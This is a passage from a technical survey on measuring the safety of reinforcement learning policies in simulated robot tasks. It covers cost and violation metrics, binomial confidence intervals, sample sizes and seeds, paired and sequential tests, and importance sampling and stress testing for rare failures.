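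The policies stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes. Median returns in those safe episodes were 2,931 and 2,962, so the robots were doing the task while staying safe. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. Each of these figures describes one policy, and the Walker2d policy was better than most. The mean return over all five Walker2d runs was 1,617.

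Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when safe, high-return episodes are frequent. This is partly true by definition, because a worst-10% cost within budget requires at least 90% of episodes to stay within budget. The more useful finding is that frequent safe episodes and high returns occurred together in locomotion but not in navigation.

One likely reason is that the starting states vary much less in locomotion. The walking robots begin every episode in nearly the same pose and with the same speed limit, while a navigation policy faces a new layout each time. Because the tested policies took no random actions, the differences between a policy's episodes must have come mainly from the layouts and the later goal positions. Researchers could replay the ten worst layouts to find out what made them difficult.

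### Adding hazards to the same task

Tetteh and Fleming also trained one OQ-SAC policy for each of five numbers of hazards in PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Worst-10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

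As the number of hazards rises from one to four to eight, the average return hardly changes, but the share of episodes that stay within budget falls from 90% to 34%.

The policy trained with two hazards has the highest within-budget rate, but it earns no reward and its failures are severe. Its ten worst episodes cost 1,162 in total. Four of them were within budget and contributed at most 100 of that, so the six over budget averaged at least 177, compared with 41 for the ten failures of the one-hazard policy.

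With sixteen hazards, more episodes stay within budget than with eight, but the policy does much less of the task and its worst episodes have more than twice the cost. Neither the within-budget rate nor the worst-10% cost would be enough by itself to rank these five policies. Each number of hazards had only one training run, so the odd result for two hazards could be due to chance in training.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that most of their other results come from three training runs, and that each worst-10% cost is an average of only ten episodes. They also point out that every task on which a method succeeded was a locomotion task, so they can't separate the effect of task type from the effect of the cost distribution.

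Tomilin and colleagues show how unreliable results from three runs can be. They trained each method 20 times on eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals to account for chance differences between runs. The interval extended about 40% on either side of the mean with three runs and about 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20.

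The small differences between SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on PointGoal1 may therefore be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the worst-10% cost was at least 4.4 times the budget in all nine rows of the first experiment.

### Duration, extremes and violations during training

An episode's total cost does not distinguish one long violation from many short ones. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) does, because it is the length of the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. An episode with 20 unsafe steps has a longest run of 20 if the steps are consecutive and 1 if they are all separate. The difference matters for harms that build up over time, such as a motor overheating.

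EMCC also gives a bound on the strict rate. The longest run of unsafe steps in any unsafe episode is at least one step, so the probability of an unsafe episode is at most EMCC. If each unsafe step costs 1, EMCC is at most the mean cost, so this bound is at least as tight as the one from the mean cost.

But EMCC is still an average over episodes. In the earlier example, policy A has 20 unsafe steps in every episode, and policy B has 400 in 5% of its episodes. If the unsafe steps are consecutive, both policies have an EMCC of 20.

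Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training with "cumulative violation". At each point in training, they calculate how far the average episode cost is above the budget, counting the excess as zero when the cost is below budget. They average this excess over training and divide the result by the budget. If the average cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, and the budget is 25, the cumulative violation is 0.5.

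This measure shows differences that the final results do not. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, four methods ended training within budget, but three of them had exceeded it earlier in training. For one of the three, P3O, the average excess was larger than the whole budget. This would matter if training took place on a real robot.

Cumulative violation can still miss rare failures. Policy B's average cost is always 20, so its cumulative violation would be zero even though one episode in 20 has a cost of 400. Tomilin and colleagues also use the costs of evaluated policies, whereas Ray and colleagues recommend that a training measure count everything the agent did.

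OmniSafe's *Case Study* comes closer to an episode-by-episode record. It plots the distribution of episode costs throughout training and compares algorithms by their largest violation ("extremes") and by how often the cost stays below the limit ("distributions"). The second measure is a within-budget rate over all of training, so it mixes early policies with later ones.

The plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can remove the failures that matter most. Policy B has a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 87, so this filter would remove every episode with a cost above about 282. Its bad episodes all have a cost of 400, so the policy would appear never to fail. The filter removes every bad episode whenever the cost of an episode is either zero or one fixed amount and fewer than 10% of episodes are bad.

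Results for P3O also differ between the two suites. In OmniSafe's experiments, its costs fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's and exceeded the limit less often. In CRAX, it had the highest cumulative violation of four methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, on nearly every task where violations occurred. The suites differed not only in their measures but also in their tasks and length of training, which was 10 million steps in OmniSafe and 500 million in CRAX. Neither result shows that P3O is generally safe or unsafe.

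### Whether counting every violation is too strict

Some researchers may object that cost in a simulator is an arbitrary stand-in for harm. A Safety Gym hazard is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through undamaged, and the designers chose its size. An episode fails the strict test whether the robot clips the edge for one step or spends the whole episode in the middle. On hard tasks, nearly every episode might fail, so the strict rate would not help to compare methods. In the eight-hazard test above, only 34% of episodes were within a budget of 25, so the strict rate can be at most 34%.

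The average cost has the same weakness, because it is calculated from the same circles. It also depends on how many points each unsafe step adds. Doubling that number doubles the average but leaves the strict rate unchanged. In CRAX, researchers can assign speeding a fixed cost or one that rises with the excess speed. For the same behaviour, these options give different averages but the same strict rate.

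The budget is also arbitrary. In CRAX, a time step lasts 0.05 seconds for the four-legged robot and 0.008 seconds for the small rolling one. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 allows the four-legged robot 1.25 seconds of unsafe behaviour and the rolling one 0.2 seconds.

The strict rate can indeed be very sensitive to where the boundary lies. If many episodes only touch the edge of a hazard, making the circle slightly smaller could raise the strict rate a lot while barely changing the average cost. Publishing the whole distribution of episode costs along with the mean solves much of this problem, because readers can then calculate the strict rate, as well as the within-budget rate for any budget they consider reasonable.

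Publishing the cost of each episode would take little extra work. Tomilin and colleagues already run 128 test episodes for each final policy, so they could publish all 128 costs without running more simulations. Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting worst-case costs together with the frequency and return of safe episodes. Readers could calculate all of these if papers published each episode's return beside its cost.

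If the cost function leaves out a harm, no summary of the costs will include it. In CRAX's pushing task, for example, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, but not when the block it pushes passes through one. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They argue that separate safety rules are still useful because rules such as not hitting people carry over between tasks.

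Counting every violation is reasonable when a rule forbids contact with people, since a single contact can injure someone. If the constraint is only a circle drawn on a simulated floor, reporting the share of episodes that stay within budget at several budgets, including zero, is more informative than reporting the share at zero alone.

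## Statistical tests: how many episodes support a safety claim

In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, one HalfCheetah policy stayed within budget in all 200 episodes. Its true failure rate could still be 1.5%, because a policy that fails that often gets through 200 episodes without a failure about one time in 20. An upper limit calculated this way depends only on the number of episodes and the number of failures.

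### From a count to a failure rate

Let q be the probability that an episode fails. If failing means any violation, 1 − q is the strict rate. If it means a cost above the budget, 1 − q is the within-budget rate. When n independent episodes each fail with probability q, the number of failures, k, follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = (n choose k) × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k episodes out of n. The estimate of q is k/n, and its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n).

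If each start is drawn independently from ρ, every episode has the same chance of failing, averaged over possible starts, even if some starts are harder than others.

Textbooks usually calculate a 95% interval by treating the error in the estimate q̂ = k/n as a bell curve:

q̂ ± 1.96 × √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n).

The normal approximation works well for 50 failures in 100 episodes, where it gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 60%. With three failures in 100, the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%. With no failures it is 0% ± 0%, even after a single episode, which wrongly implies that the policy is certain never to fail.

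Running more episodes doesn't reliably fix the problem, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 episodes but only 79.2% of the time with 592. When there is exactly one failure, the interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 episodes but stops just short of it with 592. This happens in about 15% of such tests, and with 592 episodes all of those intervals miss the true rate.

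### The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution itself. Its 95% upper limit is the value of q at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%. With no failures, that means

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If all 100 episodes in a test are safe, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. Whatever the true rate is, a limit calculated this way will be at or above it in at least 95% of repeated tests.

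A safety claim needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the calculation above assigns the whole 5% error to that limit. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit for 100 safe episodes to 3.6%. Papers should state which kind of interval they report.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but uses it differently. It includes every q for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from q instead of from q̂. Solving for q gives

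(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(q̂(1 − q̂) + z²/(4n)), with z = 1.96.

The three methods give these two-sided 95% intervals for the failure rate:

| Method | 0 failures in 100 | 3 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one of two choices for 40 trials or fewer. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the stated confidence level must always hold.

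A safety claim is a good reason to insist on an upper limit that meets its stated confidence level. After 100 safe episodes, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit (z = 1.645) on the failure rate is 2.6%. A policy with a failure rate just above that has a 7% chance of producing 100 safe episodes, so the limit can be too low 7% of the time instead of at most 5%. The two-sided Wilson interval's coverage can drop to 83.8% at very low failure rates, but the intervals that miss there lie above the true rate, so they make the policy look less safe than it is.

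### How many episodes are enough

The table shows how many episodes a tester must run to put the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit at or below a target:

| Failures seen | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

A good policy can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the target failure rate is 1% and the policy's true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. A tester who expects a few failures should plan a longer test that permits them.

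The number of episodes needed grows quickly as the policy's failure rate approaches the target. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies that a buyer can't inspect. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 episodes if none fail, but 2,275 if 100 of them (4.4%) do.

Measuring a small failure rate takes more episodes than showing that it is below a limit. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin of error relative to the size of the rate. A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be informative when the failure rate is 0.1%. Measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value, from 0.08% to 0.12%, takes about 96 failures and therefore about 96,000 episodes. Testers can reduce the number of episodes by starting more of them from dangerous states and reweighting the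 results.

### What the interval assumes

The calculation requires independent episodes, starts drawn from the stated ρ and a policy that doesn't change during the test. GS and colleagues make the episodes independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state before each one and drawing new noise. The episodes would not be independent if each started where the last one ended, because one bad region could cause several failures in a row.

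A software mistake can also make episodes dependent. If ten copies of a simulator share a random seed and run the same 30 episodes, the 300 safe results support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, not the 1% that 300 independent episodes would support.

The interval also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) combines robot episodes from all the tasks in a benchmark into one success rate, and acknowledges that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. The result is a fair average for those tasks, but it doesn't bound the success rate on a new task or on the hardest task in the set.

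### Training seeds and test episodes

Many papers draw conclusions about an algorithm from tests of a few policies, each trained with a different seed. A large number of episodes can make this evidence look much stronger than it is.

Suppose 80% of training seeds produce a policy that never fails and the other 20% produce one that fails in half its episodes, so the algorithm's average failure rate is 10%. A researcher trains three policies and runs each for 100 episodes. With probability 0.8³, or 51%, all three are policies that never fail, so all 300 episodes are safe. If the researcher treats these episodes as 300 independent tests of the algorithm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1.0%, a tenth of the true average. The limit should be below the true rate in at most 5% of studies, but here it is too low in about half of them.

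With m seeds and n episodes per seed, the variance of the measured average is

τ²/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(mn),

where τ² is the variance of the failure rate between seeds. In the example, the two terms are 0.0133 and 0.0002. Running more episodes reduces only the smaller term. The 300 episodes are worth about as much as seven independent episodes, each with a newly trained policy.

The test episodes do support the claim that the three policies tested have an average failure rate of at most 1.0%, with 95% confidence. A company that plans to install one particular policy doesn't need to know about policies trained with other seeds, so it should use all its test episodes on the one it will install.

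For a claim about the algorithm, each training run can count as one trial. If three runs all produce policies that meet a safety requirement, up to 63% of seeds could still produce policies that don't, at 95% confidence. With ten successful runs the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 successful runs. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) count this way in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, where each trial is a full run, including training, of a system that uses language models to set up robot training. Ten successes in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate.

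A researcher could also pool the episodes from all the training runs and calculate an interval by resampling them, a method called the bootstrap. The interval shows how much the result might change with new episodes, but not with new training runs.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that testing at more sites may be more useful than training with more seeds when results differ mainly between sites.

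### Comparing two policies on the same starts

Showing that one policy is safer than another can take more episodes than testing either against a fixed limit. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 trials per policy.

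Robot-learning studies often use far fewer episodes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) discusses an example in which two policies get 20 trials each and their success rates differ by 18 percentage points. Even with that difference, there is more than a one in ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is the better one.

Running both policies from the same starts can make it much easier to tell which is safer. Suppose policy X fails from 30 of 1,000 starts and policy Y from 20 of 1,000. If the two sets of starts are separate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Now suppose the starts are shared, and X fails from all 20 starts where Y fails, plus ten more. The 20 shared failures give no evidence about which policy is safer. If the policies were equally safe, each of the other ten failures would be equally likely to belong to X or Y. The chance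 that all ten would belong to the same policy is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%, which is strong evidence that Y is safer.

Pairing helps because the same starts tend to be difficult for both policies. It would not help if X and Y never failed from the same start. The 50 failures would then split 30 to 20, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses paired tests to find out how little simulated warehouse robots can communicate and still finish their tasks. Each test runs a communication rule on the same 3,000 scenarios as a reference in which the robots broadcast everything they know. Let a be the probability that only the new rule succeeds, and b the probability that only the reference does. The difference in success rates is a − b, so a cautious estimate subtracts the upper Clopper–Pearson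 limit on b from the lower limit on a. A rule passes if this estimate is at least −5 percentage points.

An exploratory search suggested one promising rule for a team of eight robots. On new scenarios, the rule succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the reference. The measured loss of 4.4 points was within the 5-point margin, but the cautious estimate was 6.2 points, so the rule did not pass. The study measured task completion, but the same method works for counting safe episodes.

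### Testing many policies and stopping early

A developer who tests enough policies will eventually find one that passes by luck. Suppose 20 policies all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each runs for 299 episodes. Each has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 20 policies, each needs an upper limit at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 failure-free episodes instead of 299. Another option, which takes fewer episodes, is to pick the most promising policy and test it again on 299 new starts, so that the safety claim doesn't depend on the earlier episodes. The communication study used new scenarios for the same reason, and also corrected for the 25 rules it retested.

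Looking at the results before deciding when to stop causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester plans to run 299 episodes, but extends the test to 473 after one failure, 628 after two and 773 after three. Each number is correct for a test of fixed length. But extending the test gives a policy with a true failure rate of 1% four chances to pass, so it passes 10.7% of the time instead of 5%.

GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small test and adding episodes only while the policy could still pass. This preserves the statistical guarantee if testers use early results only to reject policies and run all the planned episodes before accepting one. They lose the guarantee if they accept a policy as soon as an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit drops below the target.

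Sequential tests allow repeated checks as trials accumulate. The STEP method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two policies while controlling the overall error rate, and needs fewer trials when the difference between them is large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends reporting a confidence sequence when a test of a single success rate stops early. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed to be valid together at every possible stopping point.

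### CORE-RL: an acceptance test with 10,000 episodes

GS and colleagues apply these methods to 12 policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a budget of 100. They run 10,000 episodes per setting and accept a policy if the upper Clopper–Pearson limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. The limits for a group of settings together have 90% confidence, so for a group of nine, the Bonferroni correction raises the confidence of each limit to 98.9%.

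These are seven of the 12 results without added noise:

| Task | Policy | Task failed | Over budget | Either | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
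| PointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

Only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO on the Ant task and PPO on the Car task would have looked excellent in a test of task completion alone, because they were trained to maximize task reward without regard to cost.

TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly failed the test on Car. A single 95% limit would have been 4.96%, and the policy would have passed. It also passed when random noise was added to its actions at 5% and 10% of their range, with 4.4% of episodes failing in each case. The noise probably didn't improve the policy, since chance could easily produce such small differences. Failing this test means that the evidence for a failure rate below 5% wasn't strong enough, not that the rate is above 5%.

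### Noise, delays and new layouts

Sensor noise increased failures far more. Gaussian noise at 5% of each sensor reading's range raised the TRPO-Lagrangian policies' combined failure rate from 0.8% to 92% on the Ant task, from 4.6% to 74% on the Car task and from 2.9% to 39% on PointGoal.

The Ant results also show why the test has to count task failures, since a policy can stay within the cost budget while failing the task. Without noise, the PPO policy exceeded the budget in 97.5% of episodes. With the sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget, but it failed the task 86% of the time. The robot incurs a cost on this task when it breaks a speed limit, so it probably stayed within budget because it fell early or never got up to speed.

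Changing the arrangement of objects in the Car task raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate from 4.6% to 19% under a change labelled "mild" and to 16% under one labelled "hard". The original 10,000 episodes gave a precise estimate of the failure rate, but only for the original distribution of layouts.

In the paper's detailed results, the same policy passes seven of the 12 settings with delayed actions, including all six with a delay of two or five time steps. The paper's text nevertheless describes the policy as unreliable when its actions arrive late.

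### Why the limits on return are so loose

For average return, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each episode's return lie between known limits a and b. With confidence 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ measured mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 episodes and the correction for nine settings, the square-root term is 0.015. The reported limits are 300 points below the measured means, which implies an assumed range of 20,000 points. On the Ant task, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return is 2,863, so a lower limit of 2,563 is informative. On PointGoal, its average return is 21.7 and the lower limit is −278, which is uninformative because a policy with zero return would also exceed it.

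Reducing the gap from 300 points to 1 would take 90,000 times as many episodes, so more testing is impractical. A narrower range would help if the testers could justify it. Clopper–Pearson limits avoid the problem because each episode counts only as a success or a failure.

### One training seed and a lenient budget

GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, always with seed 0. Testing a single policy is enough for a buyer deciding whether to accept that policy, but it doesn't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is generally safer than PPO-Lagrangian, however many episodes each policy runs, because training with another seed could reverse their ranking.

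The budget of 100 is also four times the average-cost limit of 25 used to train the Lagrangian policies, so the results don't give a strict safety rate. Even the policies that passed exceeded their training limit, with average costs without noise of 29.7 on the Ant task and 29.3 on PointGoal. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by much more on the Ant task, where nearly 80% of its episodes had costs above 100, so its average cost must have been at least 79.

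The upper limits on failure are much higher under a stricter budget. GS and colleagues repeated the calculation for TRPO-Lagrangian with several budgets, averaging the upper limits over nine settings with either no noise or small, bounded disturbances. When the budget was cut from 100 to 25, the average limit on combined failure rose from 3.2% to 80% on the Ant task, from 5.2% to 46% on the Car task and from 3.3% to 48% on PointGoal.

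## Searching for rare failures among starting states

The 10,000 episodes in GS and colleagues' acceptance test are more than enough to check a 5% failure rate, but a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes has a 90% chance of completing them all without a failure.

If each episode fails with probability p, the first failure comes after 1/p episodes on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small, so it is still about 37% after 1/p episodes. Measuring p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p episodes, which is 10 million for the policy above.

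Most of those episodes are wasted on starting states from which the policy almost never fails. Testers can save effort by searching for dangerous starting states, but the conclusions they can draw depend on the purpose of the search.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. For starting states in a deterministic system, where the failure probability φ(s) from each start is 0 or 1, the tasks are:

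| Task | What to find |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any s with φ(s) = 1 |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The s with the largest ρ(s) among those with φ(s) = 1 |
| Failure-probability estimation | p = Σ ρ(s) φ(s) |

Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook, cover falsification and failure-probability estimation before turning to formal proofs.

The probability of a policy's most likely failure is a poor guide to its overall failure rate. Suppose policy X fails from only one starting state, which has probability 1 in 10,000, and policy Y fails from 1,000 starting states, each with probability 1 in 100,000. X's most likely failure is ten times as probable as Y's, but Y fails in 1% of episodes and X in only 0.01%.

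Many falsification methods look for starts with a low return. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this doesn't work well on good policies. In the cart and pole task, every successful episode has the same return, so the return doesn't show which starts came close to failure. Their method first tries starts that a person would expect to be hard, such as a cart and pole that are already moving fast. It also spreads its tests to fill gaps between starts already tried. It found a first failure with less than half the effort of random testing.

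Testers need to spread their tests across the starting states because a policy can succeed from a hard start and fail from an easier one. In the policies that Lin and colleagues examined, some failures occurred in blocks of neighbouring starts and others at isolated points. Guessing which starts are hard helps testers find the blocks but does little to help them find the isolated points.

A search can also cover what happens after the start, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. In adaptive stress testing, a second policy learns to choose these disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this policy earns reward for causing a failure and for choosing likely disturbances, so it looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports testing a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, with this method. The search found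 several kinds of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that the reward for likely disturbances may also teach the second policy to choose only ordinary disturbances and never cause a failure. Designers often avoid this by adding a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without such a hint, using an algorithm built for problems where rewards give little guidance.

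### Drawing dangerous starts more often

Importance sampling turns failures from deliberately chosen starts into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester draws starts from a distribution q instead of ρ and gives each start the weight w(s) = ρ(s)/q(s). If cᵢ is 1 when episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ) cᵢ.

A start that is 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use has a weight of 1/50. The average of w(s)c over draws from q is

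Σ q(s) × [ρ(s)/q(s)] × φ(s) = Σ ρ(s) φ(s) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased. The only condition is that q gives some probability to every start from which the policy could fail under ρ.

The choice of q does affect the variance. Because c is 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the variance of one weighted result is

Σ ρ(s)² φ(s)/q(s) − p².

Only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the values of q add up to 1,

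(Σ ρ(s)√φ(s))² ≤ Σ ρ(s)² φ(s)/q(s).

The two sides are equal when q(s) is proportional to ρ(s)√φ(s), so that is the best distribution to draw from.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail with probability 10%, while the other 99% are easy and fail with probability 0.001%. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.1%. The table compares three ways to draw the starts:

| q proportional to | Episodes from hard starts | Weight of a hard start | Weight of an easy start | Variance compared with random testing |
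|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (random testing) | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ√φ | 50% | 0.020 | 1.99 | 1/26 |
| ρφ | 99% | 0.010 | 101 | 1 |

With the best q, about 500 of 1,000 episodes begin from hard starts, and about 50 of those fail. The raw failure fraction is 5%, which is 50 times too high. Weighting each failure by 0.020 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.020/1,000, or 0.1%. Random testing would need about 26,000 episodes to reach the same standard error.

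Drawing starts in proportion to ρφ is no better than random testing. It draws so few easy starts that a failure from one has a weight of 101, and these rare, heavily weighted failures cancel the whole gain. Using the square root keeps enough easy starts in the test to prevent this.

Even with the best q, a tester who judges the estimate's uncertainty from the results of a typical test will underestimate it. About half of the estimate's variance comes from failures at easy starts, but only one in 200 tests of 1,000 episodes includes such a failure. When one occurs, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, tripling it.

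### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Testers have to predict φ because nobody knows it before testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) founded this approach for learned controllers in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they predicted φ on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random pose. In the other, a car had to drive along a random track without hitting a wall. The humanoid's poses came from episodes in which another policy had stayed upright, so none of them made a fall certain.

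The median humanoid policy, trained for about 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training a failure predictor on that policy's falls alone would have taken far more episodes than training the policy did. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records from the policy's training, during which earlier versions fell much more often. The predictor's inputs were the starting state, how far training had progressed and how random the policy's actions were.

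To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran one episode from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. For the car they drew 1,000 tracks each time. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starts in proportion to ρ times the square root of the predicted risk. The search results are medians over five policies for each task:

| | Car | Humanoid |
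|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

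The estimates in the last two rows are within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The gains are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop after finding one kind of failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind.

The reduction in time is the fairer measure of the benefit for simulated tests. The reduction in episodes matters more on a physical robot, where each episode needs staff and may damage the machine.

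Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Simply keeping the last version would not have reliably given the safest one.

A simpler method is to test a policy again from the starting states that led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But it found no failures for one of the five policies, which had learned to handle all of those starting states but still failed from others.

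### Failures that the predictor misses

Learning from weaker policies works only if strong and weak policies fail in related ways. Suppose the failure probability is g(s) × h, where g(s) describes how hard the start s is and h describes how weak the policy is. A predictor can learn g from weak policies, which fail often enough to provide many examples. Errors in h don't affect the test, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves q unchanged. But if the final policy fails from starts that were easy for its earlier versions, the predictor will direct the test away from those starts.

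In the example with hard and easy starts, suppose the predictor recognises only half of the hard starts and treats the rest as easy. The tester still draws starts in proportion to ρ times the square root of the predicted risk. In a test of 1,000 episodes, only about three begin from the unrecognised hard starts. About 70% of such tests include no failure from them and give an estimate of about 0.05%, half the true rate. In most of the other tests, one failure with a weight of 1.5 raises the estimate to about 0.2%. The method is still unbiased, but most testers would conclude that the policy fails half as often as it does.

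When a search misses one kind of failure, repeating it may not reveal the mistake. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer simulated a pendulum that could fall left or right. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the failures it has found, sampled falls in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 episodes, its estimates were on average 54% too low and varied by only about 5 percentage points. Delecki and colleagues' method found both kinds of fall, and its average error was 4%.

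Both methods in this comparison choose disturbances at every step, which makes weighting harder than when testers choose only the starts. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. The longest of the four tasks, in which an aircraft must avoid the ground, lasts 200 steps, so a weight of 1.1 at every step would multiply to about 190 million. The new method limits this growth by letting the chosen disturbance depend on the current state. Most of the systems tested had hand-written controllers, so the results are stronger evidence about the sampling methods than about learned policies.

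Better models of where failures occur reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce examples of driving failures. The model scored 0.43 for coverage of the true failures, compared with 0.24 for the cross-entropy method. A score near 1 would mean that almost every true failure had a generated example close to it.

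Testers can also draw some starting states at random, as usual. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train their predictor on a stand-in for the policy and update it as test results come in, but they still draw a fixed share of starts from the natural distribution. They note that this guarantees complete coverage of the failure states, though the guarantee holds only with an unlimited number of tests. If 10% of episodes are ordinary draws, finding a region with a probability of one in a million takes about 10 million episodes on average, unless the predictor also selects starts there.

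### Upper limits for weighted failures

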